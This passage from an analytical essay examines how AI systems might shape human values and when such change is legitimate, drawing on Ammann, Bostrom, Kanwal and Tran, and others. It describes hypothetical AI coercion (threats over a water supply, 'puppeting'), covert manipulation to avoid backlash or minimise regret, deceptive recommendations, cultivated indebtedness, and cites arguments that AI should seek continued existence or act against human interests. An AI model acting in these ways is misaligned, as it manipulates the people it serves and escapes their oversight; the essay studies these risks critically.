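A far more capable AI could get its way without changing people's values. People are most likely to obey without agreeing if they depend heavily on the AI and don't trust it, for example if it controls their water supply and has threatened them. They would do what it wanted where it could see them, and might keep a well of their own. Amodei imagines a more comfortable form of obedience, in which people are "puppeted" by an AI that watches everything they do and tells them what to say. They have a good life, but no freedom or pride in what they achieve. Such people would not need to share any of the AI's aims, or even know what they were.

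People are more likely to become loyal to an AI system if it is warm, it has kept them company for years and they are close to few people. They might defend the system against its critics without being able to say what it stands for, and if its aims suddenly changed, they would defend the new ones.

People are more likely to reject an AI openly when they can see its influence, have alternatives and think it is meddling in their own business. Teenagers refuse their parents' rules about friends and clothes for similar reasons. In Park and colleagues' experiment, people also refused more often as the AI took more of the decision away from them, even though the advisers appealed to people's own values. Amodei writes that a public backlash against AI is already building, though much of it concerns issues such as data centres' water use. An AI that wanted to avoid rejection would have reason to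 ask for little at a time and to leave people's visible choices alone.

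## When taking on an AI's values would be legitimate

A person who adopted an AI's values might have lost something, learned something or merely changed. Someone who comes to like jazz has merely changed, and a slave-owner who comes to see slavery as wrong has learned something. If a resident stops caring about self-government after an AI has run her town's water supply for ten years, it is harder to say which has happened, because she will judge the change by values the AI helped form.

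### The value change problem

*The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of essays by Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, starts from three premises: human values can change, some changes are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems increasingly affect which changes occur. An AI could therefore wrong people either by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones. A developer who worried only about causing bad changes might build an assistant that kept its users' values from changing at all.

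Ammann judges whether a change in values is legitimate by how it came about, not by whether the new values are good. Similarly, a voter may accept a government as legitimate because it won a fair election and still dislike what it does. Ammann focuses on the process because there is no neutral way to judge the outcome. The resident would reject her new values if she judged them by her old ones, but approve of them once she held them.

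Ammann gives examples of two people who come to love jazz. Daniel at first finds it so boring that he falls asleep at a concert, but he suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, but Daniel chose to pursue his and could have slowed down, stopped or changed course at any point, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so. Ammann calls this difference self-determination.

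When Daniel began, he did not understand what was good about jazz. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls a reason like his "proleptic", meaning that it rests on a value the person only partly understands so far. Self-determination therefore doesn't require people to understand a value before they pursue it. A resident might similarly suspect that the AI cared about something worthwhile and set out to learn what it was.

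A third listener, Finley, had no interest in jazz until a recommendation system supplied a stream of videos about it, and within weeks Finley was obsessed. Ammann finds this case ambiguous because, although Finley never set out to change and the system served a company's profits, it put much less pressure on Finley than the cult did on Elsa. An AI's everyday influence would probably resemble Finley's case more often than Elsa's.

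Such influence could narrow people's values without anyone intending it. In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann explains that an assistant can get better at predicting what people want by making them more predictable. It might steer someone who used to try new dishes towards ordering a burger and fries every time. A commenter who has studied recommendation systems objects that most of them only look for the item someone is most likely to engage with now, and that clickbait can make people less predictable. The commenter worries more about AI trained on long-term results, which could learn to plan ways to change people because doing so raises its reward. Ammann largely agrees, but points out that companies also face commercial pressure to make their users predictable.

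### Rival criteria

Self-determination has several rivals, and they disagree about these cases:

- A slave-owner meets an abolitionist who says openly that she wants to change his mind. He did not seek the argument, but he listens, finds that he cannot answer it, and frees the people he has enslaved.
- Elsa joins the cult and comes to love jazz.
- A girl of seven has had an AI tutor since she was four, and it has taught her to prize honesty.

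| What makes a change legitimate | Slave-owner | Elsa | Child with an AI tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person directed it | Mostly: he weighed the argument and could have walked away | No | No: she was too young to choose |
| The person endorses it later | Yes | Yes, if the cult succeeds | Probably, whatever the tutor taught |
| The influencer was open about it | Yes | No, unless the cult explained its methods | Only if her parents can see what it teaches |
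| The person can reverse it | Yes | Hardly, if leaving costs her every friend | Yes, if she meets people who disagree |
| It would have happened without the influencer | No | No | Unclear: someone else would have taught her values |

All three changes, including Elsa's, would pass the test of later endorsement. Openness is a weak safeguard by itself, since the cult could give recruits a leaflet about its methods and still use those methods on them. Researchers found that warning people about a writing assistant's bias did not reduce its influence.

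Requiring changes to be reversible rules out some that people might sensibly want. One reader gave Ammann the example of crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann accepts that requiring legitimacy will sometimes block good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process somehow gave each person a proper part in the change.

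The commenter on recommendation systems suggests judging an AI's actions by the values a person would have had without it. This limits the damage an AI can do, because it could not win approval by changing the person's values. But it also blocks good changes that only the AI would have brought about. If the abolitionist had been an AI, the slave-owner's unreformed values would have been the standard for judging it.

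Self-determination comes closest to matching the usual verdicts on the slave-owner and Elsa, but it may be too strict. People who start a new job or move to a new town often absorb the values of those around them without deciding to, and few would say anyone had wronged them. Self-determination also gives little guidance about children, who never choose their first values. Ammann hopes to test the idea on parenting and education.

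It may be better to judge the tutor by whether it leaves the girl more able to question what it taught her. This fits Gopnik's view of what parents do for their children. A tutor that taught the girl honesty but kept her away from its critics would fail this test, even though honesty is a good value.

### Why later endorsement is circular

An influencer can make people glad they changed by changing what they care about. Asking them afterwards whether they are glad is therefore an unreliable test of legitimacy, though it seems respectful because it leaves the verdict to them.

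Suppose that Ruth, who values self-government, rates life under the council 8 out of 10 and life under the system 2. If the handover goes ahead and her values stay the same, she will be 6 points worse off by her own standards. But if the system also gets her to care more about comfort than self-government, she might rate the council 6 and the system 9, and regret nothing, even though the water supply is the same in both cases. An AI trained to minimise regret would therefore have an incentive to change her values. Telling her what it had done would help only if she still had some standards that it had not shaped.

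Letting her earlier self decide would avoid the circle, but it would also let the slave-owner's earlier self veto his change of heart. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes weighing the values of a person's past, present and future selves. If Ruth's old and new ratings count equally, the council wins by 7 to 5.5. But the system could still win by changing her more. If it lowered her later rating of the council to 2, it would win by 5.5 to 5.

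Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition* appeals to idealised judges instead. It proposes that a superintelligent AI should do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then agree. An AI would find it hard to fool such judges, but nobody can consult them, so people would have to trust the AI's account of what their wiser selves would say. Ammann also doubts that a person has only one idealised self. Tarsney's test of informed endorsement is easier to apply but takes people's present values for granted.

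*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) looks at people's reasons for changing their values. A model that records only people's preferences can't distinguish a society's rejection of slavery from an arbitrary change of taste. The paper suggests that a new value may improve on an old one by correcting an error or omission in it, or may settle a conflict between two values by explaining when each should come first. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the person they are talking to, which sometimes calls for honesty and sometimes for tact.

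By this standard, the slave-owner has improved if he already believed that people deserve freedom and realises that he had left out the people he enslaved. Elsa can't name any mistake in her old tastes that the cult corrected. But a clever AI could point out only the omissions that suited its aims. Edelman and colleagues treat the difference between moral help and subtle manipulation as an open problem.

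They also describe a process in which other people judge whether someone would become wiser by following one value rather than another in a given situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought both the process and its result were fair. A group's verdict would be harder for an AI to influence than one person's, unless everyone in the group relied on the same AI.

### Deferring to a wiser agent

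If an AI understood morality better than people do, adopting its values might be sensible. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sets out a "principle of epistemic deference", under which people should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible because its beliefs on most topics would be more likely than theirs to be true. People already defer to doctors and engineers for similar reasons.

People also have reason to doubt their own moral judgement. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one, given humanity's moral record. If slave-owning societies had built powerful AI to serve their values permanently, it might have kept slavery going for centuries.

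One objection to moral deference, made by the philosopher Alison Hills, is that people should understand why something is wrong, which they can't do just by being told that it is. Suppose an AI tells a resident that eating octopus is wrong, and she believes it. She can stop eating octopus, but without asking again she can't tell whether the reason also applies to squid or prawns.

The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argue that practical judgement needs practice, so a judge who leaves more of the sentencing to an AI may gradually lose the ability to weigh a case. But defendants might reasonably care more about a fair sentence than about the judge's skills. People could keep much of their own judgement and much of the benefit of the AI's help by forming their own view first and then comparing it with the AI's.

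A more serious objection is that superior ability does not show that an AI has good values. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's main argument, includes his orthogonality thesis, that a system's abilities are largely independent of its final goals. An AI could understand perfectly what people mean by cruelty without caring about it.

An AI may also tell people something other than what it believes. The town's system might correctly believe that the handover would harm residents and still recommend it. Bostrom's principle therefore supports trusting an AI only if people have other evidence that it is honest and well-meaning, and a long record of predicting burst pipes is not enough. Bostrom uses the principle when discussing which values to give a superintelligence. He suggests that its builders might leave some of the choice to the system, because their own moral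 understanding is probably flawed. This advice is for people who can still decide the AI's aims, and it gives the public no reason to adopt the aims of whatever AI they end up with.

### Whether people should adapt to AI

Some writers argue that people should change their values because they will have to share the world with AI. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, think a superintelligence would have no good reason to keep to conventional human values. They expect it to ask for rights, including privacy, dignity and continued existence. They therefore argue that people and AI should develop shared values together, a process they call "super co-alignment".

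Zeng and colleagues propose that people respect AI's privacy and adapt their laws, while AI acts altruistically, keeps people safe and accepts constraints. They want humans to make the final decisions, and they want developers to build empathy into AI while people can still control it. They accept that nothing can guarantee harmony.

A human veto would protect people's values only if those values did not drift towards the AI's. If people and the AI revised their values together for twenty years, and people ended up wanting whatever the AI wanted, they would never use the veto. The expectation that a powerful AI will reject human values is also no evidence that its own are better. That expectation gives people a reason to compromise, as a small country does with a powerful neighbour, but they can compromise without changing what they care about. The shared values would be legitimate only if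 people could turn down the AI's proposals without being punished.

In *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, the historian Degroot (2026) asks what people morally owe their "potential synthetic descendants". He sees disturbing echoes of imperialism and colonialism in the exploitation of increasingly capable machines, and thinks these echoes should change how people approach alignment even if machines can never think as people do. Alignment could help machines understand what they are instead of enslaving them, and people could align themselves with the machines' needs in return.

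In *Against Safety and Alignment* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues for something similar, but only for conscious AI with human-like thought and emotion. He holds that such systems should regard themselves as people's equals and be free to choose against human interests. He thinks it would be wrong to design them for servitude even if they delighted in it.

If an AI can suffer, people should take its interests into account, but they need not adopt its values. An atheist can defend her Catholic neighbours' right to worship without coming to believe in God, by applying a value she already holds, such as fairness. Colonial powers often pressed their own values on people they considered less advanced, which is a reason to be wary of an advanced AI doing the same. An AI with its own aims would also benefit from making people feel that they owed it something, and a warm manner could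 help it do that.

### Governing how preferences change

Developers can't stop AI from affecting what people want, but they could try to limit how it does so. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat this as a control problem, like keeping an aircraft within safe limits as conditions change. Their model tracks the state of the world, a person's beliefs about it and the person's preferences. It divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. At each step, what the AI does and how it presents information can change all of these. The AI tries to improve the person's wellbeing, which it can only estimate, while staying within five constraints.

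| Constraint | What it requires | What it might mean in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The AI keeps conflict between a person's layers of preference low | It does not encourage Ruth's wish for free evenings until she neglects the council she values |
| Reflective endorsement | The person looks back without much regret | Ruth would not wish that she had voted differently |
| Bounded influence | The person's preferences stay close to where they would have been under a suitable comparison | Ruth's concern for self-government falls little further than it would have without the system |
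| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape the person's preferences do not grow | Ruth does not become more mistaken about leaks |
| Empowerment | The AI keeps options open when it is unsure what the person wants | The council keeps its manual controls |

Reflective endorsement has the circularity described above, because the model judges events by the preferences a person has at the end. Bounded influence partly repairs this by limiting how far the AI can move those preferences. At each time *t*, the model measures the gap Δ(*t*) between the person's expected preferences with the AI and those in the comparison. The AI must satisfy two limits:

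Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every time, and the sum of all the gaps ≤ *B*

Suppose the system lowers Ruth's concern for self-government by half a point on a ten-point scale in the first month, and it stays there. If δ is 1, this is within the first limit. But every month adds another 0.5 to the sum, so if *B* is 12, the system reaches the second limit after 24 months, even though its influence on her has not grown since the first month. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to control the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap, so it would allow a drop of 0.9 points overnight but forbid a drop of 1.1 points spread over twenty years.

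Any tight limit of this kind would also stop an AI from changing a slave-owner's mind. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing an outcome with what would have happened without intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. Someone must still decide which changes count as improvements. Kanwal and Tran also discuss an earlier rule that lets an AI act only if the result would be at least as good as inaction by every set of values under consideration, which they think would often lead it to do nothing.

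### The danger of frozen values

An AI that tries to serve people's existing values can prevent them from finding better ones. Drawing on John Stuart Mill, Ammann argues that people have often been wrong about what matters, so they should protect their ability to change their minds. An assistant that suggests hobbies based on a man's known tastes may never mention the one he would have come to love. Similarly, an AI that screens job applicants by a firm's current criteria might reject an unusual applicant who could have led a human recruiter to realise that the criteria were too narrow.

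The model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, where assistants pull people towards a record of their past values, shows how long this could delay change. If a person's surroundings change at a steady rate, their values lag behind by

(α + λ) / (λ × *w*) steps' worth of change

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its record and *w* is how fast the person learns from their surroundings. With the model's standard settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the lag is 40 steps. Without the assistant's pull it would be 20. If the assistant updated its record five times more slowly, the lag would be 120.

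The person may not notice the delay. In the model, the gap between her values and the assistant's record of them is the same however strongly the assistant influences her, so stronger influence gives her no extra warning. The Google DeepMind researchers who built the model describe a "trust trap", in which she keeps relying on an assistant because it agrees with her, although both are out of date. Flattery would make the trap harder to escape by hiding any difference between them. The lock-in hypothesis depends on people and AI reinforcing each other's views, whereas this delay requires only an assistant that is slow to update when someone changes.

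Whole societies could also change more slowly, because institutions respond to what people value. Suppose institutions follow people's values as quickly as people learn from their surroundings. If assistants exerted no pull, society in the model would change at half the speed set by outside pressures, such as new technology. With the model's standard settings, it would change at a third of the speed set by those pressures. The researchers call this "double stagnation".

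Their remedy is an assistant that pulls people less strongly toward their older values, and updates its record of them faster, when they fall behind their surroundings. But the model assumes that the surroundings are changing in the right direction. The researchers acknowledge that it can't distinguish useful adaptation from harmful drift, and that an attachment to older values may protect people when a society is eroding human rights. There, the remedy would weaken people's attachment to their better values when they most needed them. An assistant could instead show someone what she used to care about and how her surroundings had changed, and let her decide which values to keep, though it would still have to choose which of her old opinions to show her.
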